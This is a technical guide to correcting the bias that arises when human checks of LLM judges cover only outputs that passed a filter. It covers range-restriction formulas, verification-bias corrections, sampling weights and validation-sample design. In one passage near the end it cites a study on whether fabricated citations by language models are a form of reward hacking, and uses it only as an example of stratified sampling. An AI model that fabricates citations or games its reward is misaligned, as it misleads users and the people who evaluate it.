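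Sackett and colleagues also criticize inferring u from a hiring rate. Across 174 American colleges, the average u for SAT scores was about 0.83. The colleges offered places to 62% of applicants, and if they had selected on the SAT alone, u would have been about 0.65. Case 2 corrects an r of 0.33 to 0.39 with the measured ratio and to 0.47 with the inferred one. Other researchers assumed a ratio. One team assumed a hiring rate of 5%, although its own data on studies of applicants implied about 50%.

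Sackett and colleagues revised or dropped such corrections, which lowered the average correlations of many hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews ranked first after the revision. When a study of existing employees gives no credible information about the applicant pool, they recommend leaving its correlation uncorrected, because they consider a small underestimate better than a large overestimate.

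Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in one of several replies, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the argument against correcting studies of existing employees. Oh, Mendoza and Le add that missing information about restriction does not mean there was none. They cite average ratios of around 0.70 for ability tests and 0.90 for personality tests, and earlier meta-analyses that found similar correlations in studies of applicants and of employees. The similar correlations are indirect evidence at best, because the two kinds of study could differ in other ways that cancel out a difference in range. Oh, Mendoza and Le prefer to estimate the applicants' spread from national norms, adjusted downward because the pool for any one job is narrower.

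Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they do endorse correction when the necessary information exists, but that meta-analyses usually lack it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often the old selection method resembles the new test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between different types of hiring method. If the old method and the new test correlate at 0.50, even a filter that keeps only the top fifth leaves u at 0.90, compared with 0.61 if they correlate at 0.90.

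AI filters and judges may well be closer to the second figure, especially if they share a base model. A team that still has its pipeline can measure u on fresh raw outputs instead of guessing, so the dispute matters most to anyone correcting another team's published correlation.

The advice to leave a correlation uncorrected is also less cautious for judges than for hiring tests, because it is cautious only when the filtered r is too low. In the bottom row of the table above, the filter raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56, so the uncorrected figure overstates the judge's agreement with the human raters.

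### Tests with real scores

Simulations with normal data automatically satisfy the formulas' assumptions. Gross and Fleischman used test scores from 913 schoolchildren to build six datasets that violated those assumptions, with curved relations, uneven scatter or both. They selected children using the test under study, a second test, or cutoffs on both, then applied the Case 2 formula.

When selection did not depend on the first test alone, the corrected correlation was off by up to 14% with 90% of the children kept, 21% with 80% kept, and 37% with 70% kept. Correction still reduced the error in five of the six datasets, sometimes to less than a third of the uncorrected error. In the sixth, where the regression line was steeper and the scatter around it smaller among high scorers, correction usually increased the error.

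The same paper gives a way to work out the direction of the error:

W = (slope / scatter, among survivors) ÷ (slope / scatter, in the full group)

Scatter means the standard deviation of the ratings around the best-fitting line. Case 2 is exact when W is 1, too low when W is below 1 and too high when it is above 1. The effects of a curved line and uneven scatter can therefore cancel each other out. If the true correlation is 0.60 and the scatter doesn't change, Case 2 gives 0.35 when the slope among survivors is halved and 0.75 when it is one and a half times as steep. Computing W requires ratings of the rejected outputs, so a team can only estimate from experience which way its own judge is likely to err.

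Greener and Osburn, in *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, found that the benefit of direct correction depends on the size of the true correlation. The corrected figure was always closer to the truth than the uncorrected one for correlations of 0.60 to 0.80, usually closer for 0.30 to 0.55, and no more accurate for 0.10 to 0.25. They also found the correction quite robust to uneven scatter, though it is sensitive to curves. Extreme unevenness still causes errors. For example, if ratings of high-scoring outputs have twice the usual variance around the line, Case 2 returns 0.47 for a true correlation of 0.60.

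*An improved correction for range restricted correlations* (2016) reports that the standard formula can be off by as much as 0.2 when selection is moderate to strict. It proposes a replacement that allows for a curved relationship and uneven scatter, and the replacement was more accurate in simulations with both. Even a more flexible curve still has to be extended below the cut, where there are no ratings to fit it to.

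None of these tests involved language-model judges, whose scores are often coarse, full of ties and bunched near the top. A team that has an unfiltered, human-rated sample from a similar task can test the correction itself. It can apply its filter to that sample, correct the filtered correlation and compare the result with the correlation over the whole sample. A close match would not guarantee the same accuracy on the new task, but a large difference would be a good reason not to report a corrected figure.

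### When no formula helps

If every survivor has the same judge score, r is undefined and cannot be corrected. This happens whenever a pass-or-fail judge also serves as the gate. A sample in which 195 of 200 survivors share a score is hardly better, because the correlation then depends on the other five. Pass-or-fail human labels can also lack variation. If people approve every survivor, the imputation model has no failures to learn from. Pfaffel and colleagues excluded simulated samples with fewer than five cases of either label.

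Calculating u requires the spread before filtering. A team that has deleted its rejected outputs can often generate new ones if it still has the prompts, the model and the settings. If the model has changed, the new outputs come from a different population. Selection on the human rating itself is harder to correct. Case 2 works with X and Y swapped, but it then needs the spread of human ratings over unfiltered outputs, and collecting those ratings would make the correction unnecessary.

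When a ceiling on the rating scale flattens the regression line among outputs that passed the filter, the Case 2 formula applies that flatter slope to all outputs, so the corrected correlation is usually too low. Collecting more ratings from the same filtered pool narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias.

The most serious problem arises when the relation between judge scores and human ratings changes below the cut. The rejected outputs may include refusals, broken formatting and nonsense, which the judge might spot easily or might score as highly as a decent answer. In the two curved examples given earlier, the true correlation was 0.60 and the filtered correlations were zero and 0.62, which Case 2 would correct to zero and 0.86. This error can't be detected without human ratings of some rejected outputs.

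## Recover error rates by checking some rejected outputs

The range-restriction formulas have to assume something about rejected outputs because nobody has rated them. A team that kept those outputs can replace the assumption with data by having people rate a random sample. Even a small sample helps, as long as the team gives those ratings extra weight to represent the rejected outputs that nobody checked.

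Medical researchers worked out how to do this for diagnostic tests. Doctors usually order an invasive check such as a biopsy only after a positive test, so nobody learns how many patients with negative results were ill. This causes verification bias in sensitivity and specificity computed from the checked patients alone. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, and *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) reviews it and later methods.

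### The Begg–Greenes correction

Take the judge from the earlier table of 1,000 raw outputs, half of them good. It passes 550 outputs and rejects 450. People check everything it passed, but only 45 of its rejects, chosen at random. In a typical draw they find:

| | Good | Bad | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 450 | 100 | 0 | 550 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 40 | 405 | 450 |

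The judge's true sensitivity is 0.90 and its true specificity is 0.80. Among the checked outputs, however, sensitivity is 450/455 = 0.99 and specificity is 40/140 = 0.29, so the judge seems to pass almost every good output and most of the bad ones.

The correction uses the checked rejects to estimate what the unchecked ones contain. People labelled five of the 45 good, or 11%, so about 50 of all 450 rejects should be good and 400 bad. This amounts to counting each checked reject ten times. Sensitivity is then 450/(450 + 50) = 0.90, and specificity is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.80. In general,

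sensitivity = n₁g₁ / (n₁g₁ + n₀g₀)

specificity = n₀(1 − g₀) / [n₀(1 − g₀) + n₁(1 − g₁)]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of outputs that the judge passed and rejected, and g₁ and g₀ are the shares that people labelled good among the checked outputs in each group.

The correction can reverse the conclusion about how well a test detects disease. Alonzo describes a study in which 487 hospital patients with chest pain had an ultrasound test for heart disease. Doctors then examined the arteries of 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the examined patients, the test had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%. After correction, these were 24% and 94%. The 24% is a rough estimate because only 28 patients with negative results were examined, but the test clearly missed far more disease than the uncorrected figure suggested.

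Alonzo also points out that no set of results for the unexamined patients could have produced both uncorrected figures. The same is true of the judge, because a sensitivity of 0.99 would require all 405 unchecked rejects to be bad and a specificity of 0.29 would require all of them to be good.

### If nobody checks any rejects

Without any checked rejects, the team can still estimate precision, the share of passed outputs that are good. Here it is 450/550, or 82%. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the unknown number of good outputs among the 450 rejects. If that number is g, then

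sensitivity = 450 / (450 + g) and specificity = (450 − g) / (550 − g)

If no rejects are good (g = 0), sensitivity is 1.00 and specificity is 0.82. If all of them are good (g = 1), sensitivity is 0.50 and specificity is zero. Any value of g between these extremes is consistent with the data. A team with good reason to believe that at most a fifth of its rejects are good can narrow the range to 0.83 to 1.00 for sensitivity and 0.78 to 0.82 for specificity.

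The range is much wider for a strict judge. If a judge passes 200 of 1,000 outputs and 190 of those are good, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.19 to 1.00.

### How few checks can mislead

Checking a few rejects gives an unbiased but often imprecise estimate. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives formulas for the standard errors. For the judge above, the corrected sensitivity has a standard error of 0.038 and a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.98. About 98% of the variance in this sensitivity estimate comes from the 45 checked rejects, so checking more passed outputs would hardly narrow the interval. The interval for specificity is narrower, from 0.76 to 0.84.

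The number of good outputs found among the rejects affects the corrected estimate most. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 500 patients have a scan and doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal results. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those 40 have cancer and 87% if only one does. In a published study of cervical cancer screening, researchers found no missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

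They also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which 10% received the definitive check, mostly those with high test scores. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of about 100 people would have been as precise if everyone had been checked. Checking 60% of participants did not help when almost none of those checked had low scores. By contrast, a heart study with 32 missed cases gave stable results. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

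A team that finds no good outputs among its checked rejects should therefore not report a sensitivity of 100%. If it checked 45 rejects and found none good, up to about 6% of all rejects could still be good (a one-sided 95% limit). For the judge above, that limit would mean 29 good outputs were rejected, giving a sensitivity of 0.94.

### Sampling weights for any statistic

The same weighting works for other statistics. An output's sampling weight is one divided by its probability of being chosen for human rating. In the example, every passed output has a weight of 1 and every checked reject has a weight of 10. If people rate all outputs that the judge scores 8 or higher, one in five of those scoring 5 to 7, and one in twenty of the rest, the weights are 1, 5 and 20.

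For a rate or kappa, the team adds up weights instead of counting outputs. (This is different from the "weighted kappa" of earlier sections.) For a correlation, it uses

r = Σw(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σw(x − x̄)² · Σw(y − ȳ)²]

where w is the weight, and x̄ and ȳ are the weighted means Σwx/Σw and Σwy/Σw. For the 595 checked outputs, the results are:

| Statistic | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
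| Share of good outputs | 76% | 50% |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between verdict and human label | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The agreement rate barely changes, so a team that looked only at it could easily miss the problem. Standard formulas for confidence intervals can also mislead, because they treat every rating as equally informative. A bootstrap avoids this if it resamples the passed and rejected outputs separately.

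Weighting gives reliable results under two conditions:

1. Every output in the target population had a known chance, above zero, of being rated.
2. That chance depended only on variables that the team recorded.

If a safety filter deletes outputs before anyone can sample them, they have zero chance of being rated, and weighting cannot account for them. The weighted figure then describes only the outputs that passed the filter.

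A team can use several recorded scores to choose which outputs people check. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes versions of the Begg–Greenes correction for two or three screening tests. In an AI pipeline, a team could group outputs by both the filter's verdict and the judge's, and use a separate weight for each combination. Grouping by the judge's verdict alone would not be enough, and even precision could be wrong. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that figures such as precision avoid verification bias only when the choice of what to check depends solely on the result of the test under study.

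### When reviewers choose what to check

The second condition fails when reviewers pick the rejected outputs that they suspect are good. If they are four times as likely to pick any given good reject as any given bad one, 45 checked rejects would typically include 15 good and 30 bad. Counting each ten times gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.75, although the true figures are 0.90 and 0.80.

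This is the selective-labels problem. It also arises in bail research, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Courts may base release decisions on things missing from the record, such as how a defendant behaved at the hearing. Defendants who look the same in the data can therefore differ in ways that affected both their release and their later conduct.

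If a team knew how many times as likely its reviewers were to check a good reject as a bad one, it could correct for that preference. Alonzo describes a method by Zhou that assumes this ratio is known. If the ratio is four, dividing the odds of 15 good to 30 bad among the checked rejects by four gives 1 to 8. That puts 50 good outputs among the 450 rejects and restores the correct sensitivity. The ratio is rarely known, so it is more sensible to try several. Ratios of 1, 2 and 4 give sensitivities of 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90.

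The assumption can greatly affect estimates from real data. Arifin and Yusof use records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, 471 of whom had their arteries examined. The Begg–Greenes correction reduced the scan's estimated sensitivity from 0.975 to 0.82. A model that allowed for the disease itself affecting which patients were examined reduced it further, to 0.71. A random sample of rejects would have removed the need for the assumption, because the people who draw the sample control the chance of selection.

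The economist James Heckman's selection model tries to estimate the effect of unrecorded reasons from the data. It has one equation for whether an output receives a rating and another for the rating itself, each with an error term for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that the two errors are jointly normal. Among the rated outputs, the average rating at judge score X is then

a + bX + cσ × φ(t)/Φ(t)

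Here a + bX is the line for all outputs, c is the correlation between the two errors, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in ratings. We get t from the first equation, and it is higher for outputs that were more likely to be rated. φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative probability. The last term corrects for selection and is largest for outputs that were least likely to be rated.

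To estimate c reliably, a team usually needs a variable that affects whether people rate an output but is unrelated to the output's quality. Reviewers' workload might be one. If reviewers check more rejects on quiet days and a smaller share of those they check are good, they were probably picking the most promising rejects on busy days. But if harder prompts also arrive on busy days, workload is related to quality, and the correction can make the estimate worse.

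### Combining weights with predictions

Weights ignore what the team knows about the outputs that nobody rated. Doubly robust estimation also uses a prediction for every output. If m is the predicted label, Y is the human label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and π is the chance of being rated, each output contributes

m + V(Y − m)/π

where V is 1 if somebody rated the output and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance of being good for every reject, which implies 135 good outputs among the 450. People would then expect to find 13.5 good outputs in 45 checks, but they find five. The shortfall of 8.5, multiplied by ten, is 85, and 135 − 85 = 50, the correct number.

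The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct if either of its two models is right. Here the known chance of selection made up for a poor prediction. If the predictions are right but the team has misjudged the chance of selection, the prediction errors average out to zero, so the estimate is still correct. Alonzo notes that weighting alone is biased when the model of who gets checked is wrong, and imputation when the model of the disease is wrong. Doubly robust estimation still assumes that only recorded variables affect the chance of selection, so it does not solve the selective-labels problem.

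Prediction-powered inference applies a similar idea when a judge has scored many outputs and people have rated a few of them. To estimate the average human rating, it takes the judge's average score over all outputs and adds the average of human rating minus judge score on the rated ones. In the example, the judge passes 55% of raw outputs. In a random sample, the share people would label good is five percentage points lower than the share the judge passes, so the estimate is 50%. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts the judge's weight so that a poor judge has little influence.

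The standard method assumes that the human-rated outputs are a random sample of everything the judge scored. If people rated only the 550 outputs that the judge passed, they would label 82% of them good, 18 percentage points fewer than the judge did. The estimated share of good outputs would then be 55% − 18% = 37%, instead of the true 50%.

### Correcting a pass rate

Researchers often report the share of a model's answers that a judge passes as if it were the share that people would accept. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting this pass rate with the judge's error rates, which they estimate from a set of human-rated outputs called a calibration set. Their formula comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening by Rogan and Gladen:

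share of good outputs = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, this is (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50. The judge's uncorrected pass rate is too high when fewer than two-thirds of outputs are good and too low when more than two-thirds are.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena by estimating how often each of six models won. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on these votes was accurate enough to make the corrected rate more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 on both to be accurate enough, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good.

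Lee and colleagues show that the corrected rate, unlike the estimate from prediction-powered inference, stays unbiased when the share of good outputs differs between the calibration set and the set being evaluated. This requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, but a filter can easily change them. The table below uses calibration sets from the earlier examples to correct the same pass rate of 55%. The true share of good outputs is 50% in every row.

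| Calibration set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lee and colleagues' correction | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random raw outputs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| After a gate, 90% good, error rates unchanged | 0.90 | 0.80 | 50% | 62% |
| After a gate, 90% good, only hard failures left | 0.90 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 59% |
| All passed outputs and a tenth of rejects, unweighted | 0.99 | 0.29 | Below zero | 39% |

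In the second row, the filter changes only the share of good outputs, and Lee and colleagues' correction works. In the third row, the filter has also removed the failures that are easy to spot. The judge therefore seems to miss half of all bad outputs, when it actually misses a fifth, and the formula attributes too many of the judge's passes to mistakes. The corrected estimate of 12.5% is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 55%. A larger calibration set from the same filter would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

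The error in the bottom row is easier to catch, because a share can't be below zero. But Lee and colleagues' procedure cuts off interval limits at zero, which could hide that sign of error. Weighting the checked rejects by ten would return both estimates to 50%.

### Sharing error rates between models

Because the correction needs only the judge's error rates, a researcher might measure them on one model's outputs and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

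| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong answer worse. The 95% intervals around these estimates were entirely below zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was better.

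The formula explains why. When two models share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is simply

(pass rate of A − pass rate of B) / J

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's index. As long as J is positive, this correction can never change which model is ahead. It only enlarges the gap. Dividing the uncorrected gaps by J for Qwen's answers, 0.38 and 0.53, gives almost exactly the shared estimates, so the shared error rates apparently came from Qwen. For Gemma's answers, J was only 0.09 and 0.18, which means that both judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

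Using separate calibration sets corrected the direction of the estimated lead but not its size. Even with twice as many human labels, the PPI++ intervals lay entirely above the true lead. Lee and colleagues' formula, applied with separate error rates, gave intervals too wide to be useful, from about −64 to +53 points for one judge and about −64 to +35 for the other.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. In biology, these figures clearly showed that sharing error rates between models was risky. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but using shared error rates still put Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically level. A small difference in J is therefore weak evidence that sharing error rates is safe.

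If a filter removes obvious failures from one model's answers but not from another's, the judge's specificity will usually be lower on the filtered answers. A team comparing the two models would need a separate calibration set for each, drawn from the outputs it intends to compare.

### When a filtered pilot fails a good judge

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule for deciding whether a judge is worth using at all. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. Arawjo advises aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human ratings, and dropping the judge if it is below about 0.2. The reason is how little a weak judge adds to the human ratings, which a formula for the effective number of ratings makes clear:

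effective ratings = human ratings / [1 − ρ²(1 − human ratings / all outputs)]

With 100 human ratings and judge scores for 10,000 outputs, a squared correlation of 0.4 between ratings and scores makes the combined estimate about as precise as one from 166 human ratings alone. At 0.2, the equivalent is about 125 ratings in theory, but Arawjo's simulations showed almost no gain in the worst case.

A pilot on filtered outputs can make a team drop a judge it should keep. A judge that correlates with human ratings at 0.60 over raw outputs has a squared correlation of 0.36, a little short of the target but well above the minimum. If an earlier filter kept only the half of outputs that the judge scored highest, the correlation in the pilot falls to 0.41 and its square to 0.17. The team would go back to human ratings alone, although the judge could have made 100 of them as informative as about 155.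 Leaving out the middling scores instead can cause the opposite mistake, because it raises the correlation to 0.68 and its square to 0.46, and the same judge would comfortably pass.

Passing the rule does not make raw judge scores safe to use. Arawjo averaged the scores of six judges on 860 essays by students learning English, covering four topics. The averages agreed well with human ratings (weighted kappa of 0.66 on 120 essays), but a test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no such difference (p = 0.47). The judges had favoured one topic and marked another down slightly. Prediction-powered inference removed the false finding (p = 0.31), using 30 human-rated essays per topic. This worked because those essays were drawn at random from all the essays on each topic, including those the judges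 had scored badly.

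## Design a validation sample that avoids the distortion

A team that still controls its pipeline can avoid most of these corrections by choosing which outputs people will rate before a filter removes any. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Store every output before the first filter acts, along with every score that the filters and the judge give it.
2. Name the target population, the outputs that will be present when the judge makes its decision.
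3. Finish adjusting the judge on other data, then leave its prompt and settings alone.
4. Draw outputs at random from the stored outputs that belong to the target population.
5. If a random draw would contain too few outputs of an important kind, divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw a set number at random from each.
6. Ask people to rate the outputs without showing them any scores or telling them which outputs passed the filter.
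7. Apply sampling weights when computing agreement over the whole pool.

Step 3 is easy to break by accident. Arawjo counts even informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after looking over disagreements, as cheating if the same outputs are later used to check the judge. Those changes fit the judge to those outputs, so it makes fewer mistakes on them than on others. *PPTBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents rebuild images as editable slides, used 50 tasks to develop its judging protocol and 50 others to choose a judge. It reports agreement on the second 50, so the figure may be slightly high, because the judge that does best on a set of tasks usually does so partly by chance.

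The team should also validate the judge in the same setup it will run in. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026), a study of meeting summaries, had its judge check facts in batches for the main results but one at a time for the validation, to match how the human annotators worked. Its agreement figure therefore does not reflect any effect of batching on the judge's verdicts.

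Step 6 matters because raters who know that a filter rejected an answer may look harder for faults, and raters who can see the judge's score may move their own scores towards it. *PPTBench* hid the model's identity, its reasoning setting, the judge's output and the other annotators' labels from each annotator. Mixing passed and rejected outputs in random order also helps, because a mediocre answer may seem good in a batch that contains only rejects.

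### Keep what the filter rejects

Each stored record needs the prompt, the version of the generating model, and every filter's score and verdict. For best-of-n, the team should keep all n candidates. Many pipelines stop at the first rejection, so rejected outputs never reach the later filters or the judge. The team can run those filters and the judge on the stored rejects afterwards.

If storing every reject costs too much, a random sample is enough. A pipeline that rejects 8,000 outputs could keep one in 20, which leaves 400, and have people rate half of those. Each rated reject then has a weight of 20 × 2 = 40. The sample must be random, because engineers who save only the interesting rejects create another filter.

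People can rate rejected outputs without the team releasing them, because the filter still blocks them from users and the raters work from stored copies. But outputs blocked by a safety filter may expose raters to abuse, private data or dangerous instructions, so the team needs trained raters, restricted access and a way to remove personal details. If some outputs are too dangerous for anyone to rate, the team should exclude them by a written rule and report their share. If it excludes 3% of outputs and the judge agrees with people on 85% of the rest, agreement over all outputs is between about 82% and 85%.

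A team that never stored the outputs its filter rejected can often generate new ones, as described earlier, and run the filter on them. If the pass rate is very different from the original, such as 35% instead of 20%, the model, the prompts or the filter has changed. If the old model is no longer available, the team can only start storing outputs now and describe its existing figure as agreement on filtered outputs.

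### Divide the ratings between passed and rejected outputs

Suppose that a system generated 10,000 outputs, that 2,000 passed the filter, and that the team can afford 400 human ratings. If people rate 200 outputs from each side, each rated survivor has a weight of 2,000/200 = 10 and each rated reject a weight of 8,000/200 = 40. Unequal weights make averages over the whole pool less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same precision, and a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates it:

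effective sample = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / (200 × 10² + 200 × 40²), or about 294. A proportional draw, which takes the same share from each side of the filter, keeps the effective sample size at 400 but includes only 80 survivors. The table gives 95% margins of error for an agreement rate of 85%.

| Survivors rated | Rejects rated | Effective sample, all outputs | Margin, all outputs | Margin, survivors only |
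|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 320 | 400 | ±3.5 points | ±7.8 points |
| 140 | 260 | 364 | ±3.7 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | 200 | 294 | ±4.1 points | ±4.9 points |
| 400 | 0 | None | Unknown | ±3.5 points |

The proportional draw is best if the judge will only grade raw outputs. If it will also rank the survivors, the team needs a usable figure for each job, and the design in the second row is a good compromise. It barely reduces overall precision and narrows the margin for survivors by about two points. Many teams default to the design in the last row, which provides no information about four-fifths of the outputs.

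Kish's formula assumes that the judge's errors vary equally among survivors and rejects. If the judge agrees with people on 95% of survivors but only 70% of rejects, the equal split estimates overall agreement only about as precisely as 260 proportionally drawn ratings would, because it takes too few ratings from the rejects, where most of the errors are.

The weights affect correlations too. If the filter kept the fifth of outputs with the highest judge scores, and the correlation over all outputs is 0.60, the equal split should produce these figures:

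| Outputs used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 200 survivors | 0.33 |
| 200 rejects | 0.50 |
| All 400, unweighted | 0.63 |
| All 400, weighted | 0.60 |

The unweighted figure is slightly too high because the sample contains more high scores than the pool does, which widens the range.

If a judge will choose among answers to the same prompt, the team needs a different sample to validate it. They should pick prompts at random and rate several answers to each. They can then compute the within-prompt correlation, but the same number of ratings will give a less precise estimate of average quality. If 81% of the variation in quality lies between prompts, as in Landesberg's data, 400 answers, four to each of 100 prompts, would estimate average quality about as precisely as 117 answers to different prompts.

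### Extra extreme cases inflate agreement

Researchers often pick clearly good and clearly bad outputs because middling ones are slow to rate. If judge scores are normally distributed, keeping only the top and bottom thirds multiplies their standard deviation by 1.21. This raises a correlation of 0.60 between judge and human scores to 0.67 without any improvement in the judge.

Weights cannot repair that sample, because outputs in the middle third had no chance of selection. The range-restriction formula can, but it assumes that the judge behaves the same way in the middle third as in the outer thirds. Rating some outputs from the middle third is safer. With 180 ratings from each outer third and 40 from the middle, the unweighted correlation is about 0.65 and the weighted one is 0.60. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 400 to about 249.

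Filtering can distort agreement on pairs in the same way. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, collected 2,990 human judgments in which the rater clearly preferred one of two submissions. The AI judge agreed with 72.4% of them. Agreement was close to 50% when the judge's scores for the two submissions differed by less than two points, and 87.0% when they differed by more than ten. A validation set made only of pairs with large gaps would have shown agreement of about 87%. *ReFigBench* treats gaps below two points as ties, which is sensible as long as readers know how many pairs that affects.

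### How recent studies drew their samples

Oversampling is still useful when one label is rare. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a verifier to check whether citations were real and a language-model judge to review some of the verifier's decisions. In an initial check by hand, the whole pipeline was right on 96% of citations. But 88% of the citations checked were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The difference was four citations, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

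The researchers then drew 150 citations from four strata, with sampling weights, and labelled them without seeing the pipeline's evidence. When the judge had overturned the verifier and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. Its verdicts of "fabricated" were right 48 times out of 60. Accuracy was lowest for citations the verifier had accepted, where only 12 of 20 verdicts were right. The 95% interval, 39% to 78%, is entirely far below the 96% from the first check. The judge had never examined these citations, so a sample of its own decisions would have missed the problem.

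Sood and colleagues also sampled by the judge's label. Their judge breaks each summary into single facts and checks whether each is complete, faithful to the transcript, and worth recording. It called about 79% of facts faithful, so in a random sample an annotator who always said "supported" would have agreed with it about 79% of the time. They therefore aimed for equal numbers of accepted and rejected facts from each of five kinds of meeting, but could not always find enough rejected ones. In six academic meetings, the judge had rejected only 12 facts as unfaithful. Two annotators labelled 741 facts.

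The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.79 to 0.84. The judge's kappa with them was 0.71 to 0.76 for completeness and 0.57 to 0.63 for the other two checks. When the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient 87% to 94% of the time.

Sood and colleagues left these figures unweighted because they wanted to know whether the judge works on every kind of meeting, and they say that the figures do not estimate agreement on the full test set. The difference could be large for faithfulness. The two annotators agreed on about 194 of those facts, and the judge matched them on 82%. It made 34 errors, and in 32 of them it accepted a fact it should have rejected. If the judge had accepted half of the 194 facts, it was wrong about a third of those it accepted and 2% of those it rejected. In a set where it accepts 79% of facts, agreement would then be about 74%,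 and people would consider only a little over half of the facts faithful. This estimate is rough because the split was not exactly even, but it supports the researchers' advice to read the judge's scores as upper bounds.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) validated three judges with the same kind of design. Each judge's sample had 135 items, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's possible verdicts. Five experts labelled every item without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name.

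| What the judge assessed | Judge's kappa with the experts' majority | Range of kappa between pairs of experts | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model had memorized a published formula | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 | 89% |
| Scientific validity | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 92% |
| Recovery of a hidden law (weighted kappa) | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 | 67% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable enough to score the whole benchmark. They spread the items evenly so that estimates for rare and common verdicts would be about equally precise, and so that one common label wouldn't dominate kappa. They state that the results describe this sample, not average agreement over the raw output. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because it compares a judge's agreement with a majority label to agreement between single experts. The validation also provides no direct evidence about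 five of the fourteen models the benchmark tested.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* divided its outputs by model family, by trait, and by thirds of the judges' scores. In the study, 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 outputs, and all but five outputs received at least two ratings. People often disagreed about single outputs, with ICCs from 0.18 to 0.43. The study still concludes that humans and judges agree about how models behave, because their average ratings of the 25 models correlated at 0.51.

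Those human averages come only from the selected outputs. If the study used the same score cutoffs for every family and took equal numbers from each third, it would have pulled the human averages of high-scoring and low-scoring families towards the middle. Weights would undo this, so a team that stratifies by judge score and then compares models needs them even if it never reports an overall agreement figure.

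Two other studies did apply weights. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) drew seven images for every combination of experimental condition and judge score, 168 in total, so that the sample would not consist mostly of easy cases. The judge's kappa with each of the four annotators was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the annotators' average of 0.53 with each other. After weighting, the judge's scores were 0.067 points lower than the average human's. An offset that is the same in every condition would not affect comparisons between them, and the study found no sign that it differed (p = 0.95). But with about 21 images per condition, the study could have detected only a large difference.

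*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a study of machine-written exam questions, took 100 random questions of each type and added 30 that its working judge had failed. It compared that judge with several independent ones and reported kappa both for the sample as drawn and after weighting each type to its usual failure rate. The study identifies the weighted kappa as the one that describes the questions in use. Both kappas measure agreement between judges rather than agreement with people, but publishing both is a good practice to copy.

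### Choose the number of ratings

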